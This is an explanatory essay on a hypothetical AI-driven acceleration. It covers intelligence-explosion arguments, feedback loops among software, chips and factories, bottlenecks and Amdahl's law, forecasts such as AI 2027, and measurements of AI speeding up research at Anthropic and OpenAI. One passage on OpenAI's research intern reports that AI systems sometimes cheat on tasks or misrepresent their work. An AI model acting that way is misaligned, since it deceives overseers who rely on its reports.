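# The order and the limits of an AI-driven acceleration in software, hardware and industry

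## What would an AI-driven acceleration be, and what counts as a bottleneck?

An AI-driven acceleration is a rise in the pace of technological progress that would come from AI systems doing the research, engineering and eventually physical work that people do now. The best-known version is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, which compresses years of advances into months or less. An industrial explosion would be a period of very fast growth in physical production, with AI directing the labour and robots building more robots. Both are hypothetical. How fast and how far either could go depends on its bottlenecks, which are the inputs that run short along the way.

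### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

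Good (1959) gave an earlier version in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which goes back to a lecture at IBM in December 1958. This version required less of the machine, which only had to be good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, for people to use it to design a better one. Good expected a very short transition because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared some critical size.

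Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's argument implies a repeated process in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else. The argument gives the direction of change but leaves out most of the quantities that determine whether the process produces an explosion or a modest gain that soon dies away. It contains no figure for how much better each machine is than the one that designed it, how long a round of design takes, or how much equipment and electricity a round uses.

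### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do some of its researchers' work. The system writes code, runs experiments and proposes changes to how the company trains its models. Some of those changes succeed, and the next system is more capable, needs less computing power to run, or both. The company then uses the new system for research. A more capable system can take over tasks that people still had to do, and a more efficient one lets the company run more copies on the same chips. The company now has, in effect, a larger and better research staff to look for the next improvement.

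This kind of feedback is older than AI, since engineers have long used better chips to run better tools for designing chips. For Chan and colleagues, AI differs in how much of the work the product itself would do, because as AI systems replace people in a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up a growing share of the work that leads to the next one. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a gradual route in which AI systems take over more and more of the activities that people had kept for themselves. AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do all of its cognitive work without human labour.

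*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines acceleration as progress in which each step in capability, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. If full automation made AI research five times as fast and the pace then stayed there, that would be a single jump, not an acceleration. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. Davidson and colleagues would count a large enough single jump as an intelligence explosion, whereas Chan and colleagues require self-sustaining acceleration for a software-only explosion. Whether a loop produces a single jump or self-sustaining acceleration depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times a technology's quality doubles for each doubling of the cumulative effort put into it.

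### Stages and units

AI systems need both software and chips, and AI could improve either. In a paper for the research institute Forethought, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops.

- In the software feedback loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the result is better AI on the same chips.
- In the chip technology feedback loop, AI improves the quality of chips, so that the same factories turn out more computing power. This covers the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes machines for the factories.
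- In the chip production feedback loop, AI and robots increase the quantity of chips. They build and run the factories, and they also mine and transport the raw materials.

More computing power feeds back into AI even if the software stays the same, because developers can use it to train more capable systems or to run more copies of the systems they already have.

The last stage is wider industry. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI workers first speed up science and technology in general, and robots then build factories, solar panels and more robots. The stages would probably begin in this order, because software is entirely digital and factories are not. Each stage would continue after the next one began.

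Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so it puts gains from chips and from software on a single scale. A company that acquires ten times as many chips and makes its software ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. Because the numbers soon become unwieldy, writers in this field count in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. Orders of magnitude can be added, so the company gains two, one from chips and one from software.

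The same multiplication gives the size of an AI workforce, which Ord writes as computing power times efficiency. If a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers and the software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 2,000 on the same chips. Ord cautions that this measures only the number of workers, not whether they are getting cleverer, so a model that uses it describes a "labour explosion" and does not show how an intelligence explosion would unfold.

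### Kinds of growth

Exponential growth is the slowest of three very different patterns in the mathematics of feedback loops, although the word is often used loosely to mean "very fast". Let A stand for the quality of AI software. Growth is exponential if A improves at a speed proportional to A itself, as a bank balance does at a fixed rate of interest. It is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate also rises as A rises. Some growth of this kind is hyperbolic, which means the rate rises so steeply that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The table gives an invented example in which all three patterns start at 2 and reach 4 after one year.

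| Growth | Speed of improvement is proportional to | Value after 1, 2 and 3 years | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A | 4, 8, 16 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Faster than exponential, never infinite (double exponential) | A × log A | 4, 16, 256 | 12, 7, 5, 3.9 |
| Hyperbolic | A² | 4, then infinite at year 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

The last column shows the reason for the difference. In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds 24 months, so the equation fits infinitely many doublings into two years. In the double exponential row, the doublings also get shorter, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, and A is finite at every date. Ord gives a general test. If f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A, the time each small gain takes is its size divided by f(A). If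 the sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is finite, the growth has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up.

Economists usually write the speed of improvement as A raised to some power. If the power is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is any higher, growth is hyperbolic, with nothing in between. Ord shows that this gap comes from the chosen formula, since a double exponential grows faster than an exponential but doesn't become infinite in finite time.

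No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models thinks otherwise. Some factor that the equation omits limits the growth first, much as crowding limits a population that has grown exponentially. Until then, a hyperbolic model can still be a good description over many orders of magnitude. Such equations often omit the generation time, which is the time that one trip round the feedback loop takes. Ord shows that if every trip takes at least some fixed amount of time, there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the improvement from each trip.

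### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the pace of the whole process however much the other inputs grow. For example, *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the means of dividing work among many researchers, coordinating them and combining their results. If a project can keep only a hundred researchers usefully busy, another ten thousand will add almost nothing until someone finds a better way to organise them.

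Some bottlenecks delay a stage only once. A new chip factory, for example, produces no chips until it is complete, however good the available designs are, but the delay ends once the factory is running. If every cycle of a loop includes a similar wait, the delay becomes part of the generation time and limits the pace for as long as the loop runs.

Other bottlenecks lower the speed of a stage that is already under way. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if they think of new ideas faster than they can test them, progress follows the pace of the testing. Diminishing returns, the first of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues list, have a similar effect. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the same rate of progress takes more and more labour. (The other three are limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply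 take a long time.)

A cap limits how far a stage can advance, however much time is available. For example, physics limits how much computation a chip can do with a given amount of energy. A stage may advance at full speed until it nears its cap. A cap on one stage can also move when another stage advances. Davidson and colleagues expect that better chips would make room for further software improvements even after software progress had levelled off on the old ones.

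The same input can delay an acceleration, set its speed or cap it at different times. With electricity, a finished data centre may first stand idle while it waits for a grid connection. Later, power stations may be built more slowly than chip factories, so that the power supply sets how fast new chips come into use. In the very long run, the sunlight reaching the Earth caps the use of solar power on its surface. Someone who says "electricity is the bottleneck" could mean any of these, and they have quite different consequences for an acceleration.

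A bottleneck is durable if more or better AI labour does little to remove it. A shortage of programmers is not durable, since AI systems can do programming. Whether a shortage of data is durable depends on the field. Chan and colleagues observe that in mathematics and coding, AI models can help relieve the shortage by attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. In biology, progress may have to wait for slower and costlier results from the real world. Chan and colleagues also give the example of vaccines, where AI could speed up the design, but somebody still has to manufacture the doses, distribute them and give them to people one at a time. Durability is separate from severity, since a bottleneck that stops all progress may last only a month and a mild one may last for decades.

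### Amdahl's law

The basic arithmetic of bottlenecks comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the view that the way to faster computing lay in connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, and that this housekeeping seemed to be sequential: one step had to follow another, so extra processors would not help. Specialised machines might cut the housekeeping to a half, though hardly to a third, of its usual amount. Even then, he calculated, it would hold the whole computer to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing. His paper contains no equations, but the rule that now carries his name fits on one line:

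overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/s)

Here F is the share of the original working time that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes.

Suppose AI makes 80 days of a 100-day research project five times faster and leaves the other 20 days unchanged. The 80 days shrink to 16, so the project takes 36 days and is about 2.8 times faster overall. If AI instead does 90 days of the work instantaneously, ten days remain. The project is then 10 times faster, and no improvement in the AI's share of the work can raise that figure. If only half the work speeds up, the project can become at most twice as fast, whatever resources go into that half, as HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes of computer programs.

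The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on which part becomes faster. In an example from Saylor Academy, which publishes online courses, a program spends three quarters of its running time in one part and a quarter in another. Doubling the speed of the longer part makes the whole program 1.6 times as fast, while making the shorter part five times as fast speeds up the program by a factor of only 1.25.

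The work that AI doesn't speed up also takes a growing share of the time. In the 36-day project, its share has risen from 20% to 56%. The last few per cent of automation also add more speed than the first. If AI does 90% of a project instantly, the project becomes 10 times faster, and at 99% it becomes 100 times faster. Models of an intelligence explosion therefore treat full automation very differently from nearly full automation. However, Amdahl's law limits only speed, so a research programme that can never go more than ten times faster than today's may still eventually discover everything there is to discover.

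The formula also assumes a fixed task, with slow steps that nobody can drop, shrink or replace. In a caption for a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that users can give a larger machine a larger problem. The sequential part can then become a negligible share of the work, which makes great numbers of processors very efficient. Researchers with abundant AI labour might likewise turn to projects that contain less of the slow step. Whether they could would depend on the step, since a team can often replace an experiment with a calculation but cannot produce chips without a factory.

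## Why is software expected to speed up first, and factories last?

In the Forethought paper, Davidson and colleagues argue that software will speed up first because each cycle of the software loop takes less time than a cycle of either hardware loop, and because AI will be able to do software research before it can do chip research or factory work. The first claim is based on familiar facts about training runs and factories, but the second is a forecast, and it is the one critics mostly dispute.

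### How long each loop takes

A better training method speeds up research only after someone has trained a model with it. When the paper came out in March 2025, training a new leading model took about three months, which was the main delay in the software loop. Developers can make some improvements without this wait, sometimes within days, by fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better prompts and tools.

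Better chips take longer to have an effect than better software. Chipmakers need months to fit a new technology into their factories, and then many more months to make enough of the new chips to matter. The chip production loop is slower still, because a new factory takes years to build.

Suppose AI took over software research and chip research on the same day, and one cycle of the chip loop took a year. There would be time for four training runs in that year. If each run doubled software efficiency, effective compute would be 16 times higher before the first better chips contributed anything. Software would therefore lead even if AI learned to do both jobs at the same time, and Davidson and colleagues think it could then account for the vast majority of early progress.

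These delays are typical figures, and each loop contains faster and slower work. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, but when ASML improves its lithography machines, it has to build them and chipmakers have to install them before anyone gets a better chip. Some software research is slow too, such as research that needs data from physical experiments. Davidson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that each loop will end up moving at the pace of its slowest part. The first is that the slow parts contribute little of the progress (they think basic materials science improves chips less than design and ASML's research do), and the second is that AI progress from the fast parts would shorten the remaining waits. The first reason describes progress so far, and it could stop being true if the fast parts ran out of improvements, because most further progress would then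 have to come from the slow parts.

### Which work AI could take over first

AI companies already have most of what they need to automate their own research. They can generate the training data themselves and observe their own workflows in detail. They also have a strong incentive to begin there, because software improvements bring benefits soonest.

Chip research is harder to automate, even though the paper counts only its cognitive work. Individual specialists outside AI companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on from master to apprentice, so AI developers have less data to train on. The tasks are also more varied. Results take longer to check, because a new way of making transistors needs a physical test, while a computer can run a new program and check the result immediately.

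Chip production covers the widest range of work, from mining to running the finished factory. Automating much of it would require advanced robots, and Davidson and colleagues note that robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

A company or government in a hurry would therefore begin with post-training enhancements and move on to slower kinds of improvement as the quick ones ran out. It would turn to chip designs that existing factories can produce before anything that requires new factories. It would also look for ways to shorten the delays, such as building factories faster.

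Some of these reasons are more lasting than others. A chip company has access to its own workflows, just as an AI company does, and the two could share data if both stood to gain. The need for physical tests would be harder to remove.

### How likely each loop is to accelerate, and how far it could go

By the paper's estimates, the loops that start later are more likely to sustain an acceleration by themselves. The table gives the estimates for each loop on its own.

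| Feedback loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delays | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a model: about 3 months | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Changing factories: months. Printing a stock of chips: many months | About 65% | About 6 |
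| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Building factories: years | About 80% | About 5, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The percentages also leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the overall chance they give for acceleration is lower. In the paper's summary, they say a software explosion is more likely to accelerate than not, but in the table they put the chance at about 50%.

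The figure for software comes mainly from an estimate that doubling cognitive effort doubles software quality about 1.2 times (range 0.4 to 3.6). For chip technology, the historical record suggests that computing power per dollar doubles about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. The case for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots as long as there were enough raw materials, and any improvement in the robots would increase output further.

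The estimates of room for growth compare today's technology with physical or biological limits. If developers needed 10^29 calculations to train the first AI that matched top human experts, that would be 100,000 times as many as a human brain performs while learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of five orders of magnitude. Software could then improve by another seven orders beyond the brain, though this is a guess with very wide uncertainty. Chips could improve by about two orders with the current kind of technology, and by about six if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use. Chip production is limited by the energy available to run the chips.

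Twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute would equal about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently. Chip technology would add about two more jumps. Chip production would add another two with energy from the Earth, or five with all of the sun's energy.

The loops would also work together. Davidson and colleagues give a 75% chance that software and chip technology would jointly accelerate, and 90% for all three loops. These figures would be higher if the loops' chances were independent, since the chance that at least one of the first two accelerated would then already be above 80%. So the estimates make sense only if whatever stopped one loop would probably weaken the others too.

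### The gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

The paper combines these estimates into three scenarios and treats all three as fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are not enough to drive an acceleration. Progress accelerates only when AI and robots also produce the chips. Because of the long delays, the acceleration begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, but there is so much room for growth that effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster.

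The bumpy scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude, or roughly one GPT-sized jump. The hardware loops take over later, starting fairly slow and ending up extremely fast.

In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI can shorten the delays in chip technology and chip production, so the hardware loops are moving quickly before anyone notices software levelling off, and the whole process would look like one continuous acceleration.

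The rapid scenario therefore needs software to have a lot of room for growth and AI to cut the time factories take. Evidence about algorithms can't settle the second condition. Because every loop has built-in delays, Davidson and colleagues think an explosion is unlikely to be extremely sudden. They consider a doubling of effective compute every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace, conceivable as a theoretical upper limit, but they do not forecast it.

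In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, significantly superhuman AI would arrive only after long delays and industrial expansion. Davidson and colleagues say there has been relatively little strategic thinking about either scenario.

### The case for broad automation first

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs across the economy before it greatly accelerates science. They call this a "general automation explosion", and reject the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards.

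Erdil and Barnett base part of their argument on where economic growth comes from. Private research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US growth between 1988 and 2022, according to official estimates. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, which brings the total to 0.4 points. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year over the same period, so research explains only about a fifth of that growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

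The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, perhaps five times as much as a 1% increase in research would. They conclude that AI would add most to output by doing the work the economy already spends most on. The larger economy could then reinvest its output, and growth might become ten or more times faster than today.

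Erdil and Barnett accept that research may be undervalued because its benefits spread far beyond the company that pays for it, but they doubt that this effect is large enough to undermine their argument. Even assuming that research causes all productivity growth that capital and labour don't explain, they calculate that 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the figure for labour.

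The rest of their argument is that researchers are hard to automate. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from an American occupational survey and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one qualified. The others required things like handling tissue samples, using specialised equipment or directing a study. They found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

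This is a good argument against the early automation of science as a whole, but it is weaker against the Forethought paper, whose first stage is AI research. AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers. They do have to manage long projects and coordinate with other people, and Erdil and Barnett can fairly say that an AI with those abilities could also do many office jobs. Even so, AI companies might use such an AI for their own research well before other employers had reorganised their work around it.

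AI could earn most of its revenue from ordinary office work even if the earliest acceleration took place inside a few AI companies, so much of the growth argument doesn't settle where acceleration would start. Erdil and Barnett's case against that early acceleration depends on a separate claim, that researchers need more and more computing power for experiments as well as more ideas. If so, a software explosion would soon run short of chips, and AI would have to spread through the chip industry and its suppliers before progress could speed up much further. Erdil and Barnett admit they know of no good estimate of how strongly computing power limits AI research.

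People who disagree about the order also tend to disagree about dates. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil defended a forecast of about 30 years until AI can do everything that people do remotely, and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu put it about five years, or 20%, sooner. The two were then launching the company Mechanize with Barnett. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* attributes a crucial difference between Mechanize and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to their views on how much benchmarks reveal. Someone who thinks high scores are a poor guide to real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait before AI can do that work.

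### *AI 2027* and its record so far

*AI 2027*, which Lifland published with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, gives dates for the software-first view. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another co-author, summarises the sequence: AI agents improve in 2025 and 2026, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He added that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

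The authors have compared the scenario with events twice, in Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026), *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table gives some of the predictions.

| Date in the scenario | Prediction | What the authors found |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents impress people but are unreliable | Broadly accurate |
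| June 2025 | The leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| Late 2025 | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead, with a model that is great at helping AI research | A lead of 0 to 2 months among US companies. AI helped a lot with coding but less with other research |
| End of 2025 | The leading company has $18 billion in annualised revenue | About $20 billion |
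| Early 2026 | AI automates much of coding | Very close |
| Mid-2026 | China combines its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring chips | No sign of this by August |

In February, the authors estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, they put it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

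The February results fit Erdil and Barnett's view fairly well. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the speed-up of AI research was behind it, partly because the scenario's forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, the research speed-up looked very different. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

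Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the forecasters then revised their dates. They said that if METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the scenario. The August grade averaged many kinds of prediction, including company valuations and public attention, so it is consistent with this. The forecasters now expect an AI that can take over all of AI research to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that a little below 50%.

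Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI systems do real work that is messier than test problems and succeed only at much shorter tasks. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. If Naam is right, a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores could overstate how close AI is to doing a researcher's whole job.

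METR's finding is some evidence that software research is speeding up early, though people still direct the work. It does less to refute Erdil and Barnett than it may appear to, because it concerns the computing power used for training and doesn't show how much faster research would have been with more chips for experiments. Nearly all the dates that have passed are about software, so the grades can't yet test the later part of the order, and nobody has yet seen whether chip factories will follow.

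The forecasters' August revision added the time needed to train a model on each set of software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Their model leaves out the automation of hardware research, so Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, adjusted his own forecast to account for it. He thinks this automation would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. His view resembles the bumpy scenario, in which the hardware loops matter most when software alone has stalled.

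### Why the order matters for power

In a software explosion, power would belong to whoever already owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms, because they could accelerate without waiting for new factories. Davidson and colleagues think this would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips and leading developers are. A single company might get far enough ahead to hold most of the power.

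A small lead would matter more during an acceleration than it does now. With effective compute growing tenfold each year, a company two months ahead has about 1.5 times as much as its rival. If effective compute doubled every month, the same lead would give it four times as much. The close race that the forecasters observed in 2025 may therefore not stay close.

If progress also needed better chips, the leading developers would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The governments of those countries could then influence the pace of progress by restricting what the companies supplied, even though the companies would not control the AI systems.

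An acceleration that needed new factories would involve many more countries, because it would also need mines, construction companies and power stations. Davidson and colleagues expect countries that combine a strong industrial base with permissive regulation to have an advantage, which would give China and the Gulf states a better chance of a leading role. They suggest that authoritarian governments might have a further advantage if they could keep savings rates high and so invest more of their countries' output. Power would be spread among more countries, though not necessarily more widely among their citizens.

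The public would also have more warning if ordinary jobs were automated first. Erdil and Barnett expect several disruptive waves of automation before AI transforms science or economic growth, and they think public opinion would change profoundly as these happen. A software explosion inside a few companies could be well advanced before most people noticed any change at work.

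## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before October 2025, a modest figure compared with others from the company. The first three figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The last two come from METR's 11-week investigation, as The Indian Express reports them.

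| What increased at Anthropic | Date | Increase | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote it | April 2026 | 52 times | Test with a fixed goal |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times | Count of lines |
| Researchers' output, compared with working without AI | March 2026 | 4 times | Staff estimates |
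| The same, for staff with the best internal model | October 2026 | 12 times | Staff estimates |
| Growth of benchmark scores, compared with the rate before October 2025 | October 2026 | 1.9 times | Test scores |

The first row describes one narrow task, and the last describes the progress of whole models. Most of the gain disappears between the two.

### Code and well-defined experiments

The 52-fold figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system, and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

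Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so it doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful. It shows that Claude improved very quickly at work where someone else has chosen the goal and a computer can score every attempt.

Anthropic's agents also did well on the less tightly defined problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer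 cleanly to full-scale models.

The best-known figure for everyday engineering is Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase, which rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This figure undercounts Claude's share because Anthropic's records miss some of its work. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures speed. If engineers spend most of their time deciding what a program should do and checking that it works, an AI could write nearly all the code and save them little time.

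Lines of code per engineer are a closer measure of speed, but Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts quantity and ignores quality. Some of the code belongs to projects that nobody would otherwise have started. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably would not have given an engineer four years to do it, so the fixes were a real benefit but did not save four years of work.

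### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other work records and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

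Claude led 26% of the research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, so it could rise without research getting any faster if people took as long to supervise Claude as they would have taken to do the task themselves.

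If the percentages are shares of working time, Amdahl's law implies that research would be only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads. Any further gain would have to come from the work that Claude and people do together.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been less than the human total. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. These figures measure effort and cost, so they would also rise if agents spent longer on work that led nowhere.

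OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Any intervention counted, from a one-line correction to an afternoon's work. The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the ones where it is hardest to tell whether an agent helped.

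Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figures suggest that the system still needs a lot of supervision. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. This fits Naam's point that agents do worse on real research tasks than their benchmark scores suggest.

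Anthropic's figures are more favourable. Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded, and the rate can change just because staff give it different work.

Some evidence from OpenAI depends less on anyone's judgement. Researchers there now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved their questions to another human-run channel. One team has also stopped holding its regular sessions to help researchers with failed experiments. Agents therefore seem to have removed at least one source of delay, although OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saves.

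### What researchers report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

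By October, staff using the most capable internal model reported average gains of around 12 times in informal Slack polls, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little effort, and one person's higher output does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

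In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey. It objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. It also cited its own earlier research, which had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The test scores are another reason for doubt. If every researcher did 12 times as much useful work, and progress depended on nothing else, Anthropic's models should have improved about 12 times as fast, but they improved about twice as fast. Staff probably exaggerated their gains, and their output probably isn't what limits progress.

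### Why large gains become small ones

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would let the researcher finish only twice as many projects. If each project needed as much code as before, the total amount of code would also only double.

Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of reasoning in a LessWrong post about Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. The post gives his own views, and others at METR disagree with him. In the simple example, faster coding alone could produce eight times as much code only if coding originally took up at least seven eighths of working time. Otherwise, the rest of the work must have become faster too, or engineers must be writing more code for each project.

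The last explanation is quite likely, since code now takes so little effort to write that people use it for things that were not worth the trouble before. They can build a tool to examine one experiment, or try five versions of a program where they would once have tried one. This is useful, but the fifth version will usually add less than the first, so the total amount of code can grow much faster than the research it is meant to help.

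The same is true outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes to a project) in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026. The number of commits can rise without any increase in the number of good products. A reply to Kwa's post describes a team that could test more product ideas, and test them more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before.

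Code review is now one of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's work. Engineers began to submit more code than their colleagues could check, so the company introduced an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it is merged. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. This is impressive, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. Review may not remain a bottleneck, though, because AI can do more of it as it improves.

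Choosing what to work on is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and new projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up very little of the text that agents produce. That measure probably understates AI's part in planning, because a one-sentence decision can lead to thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

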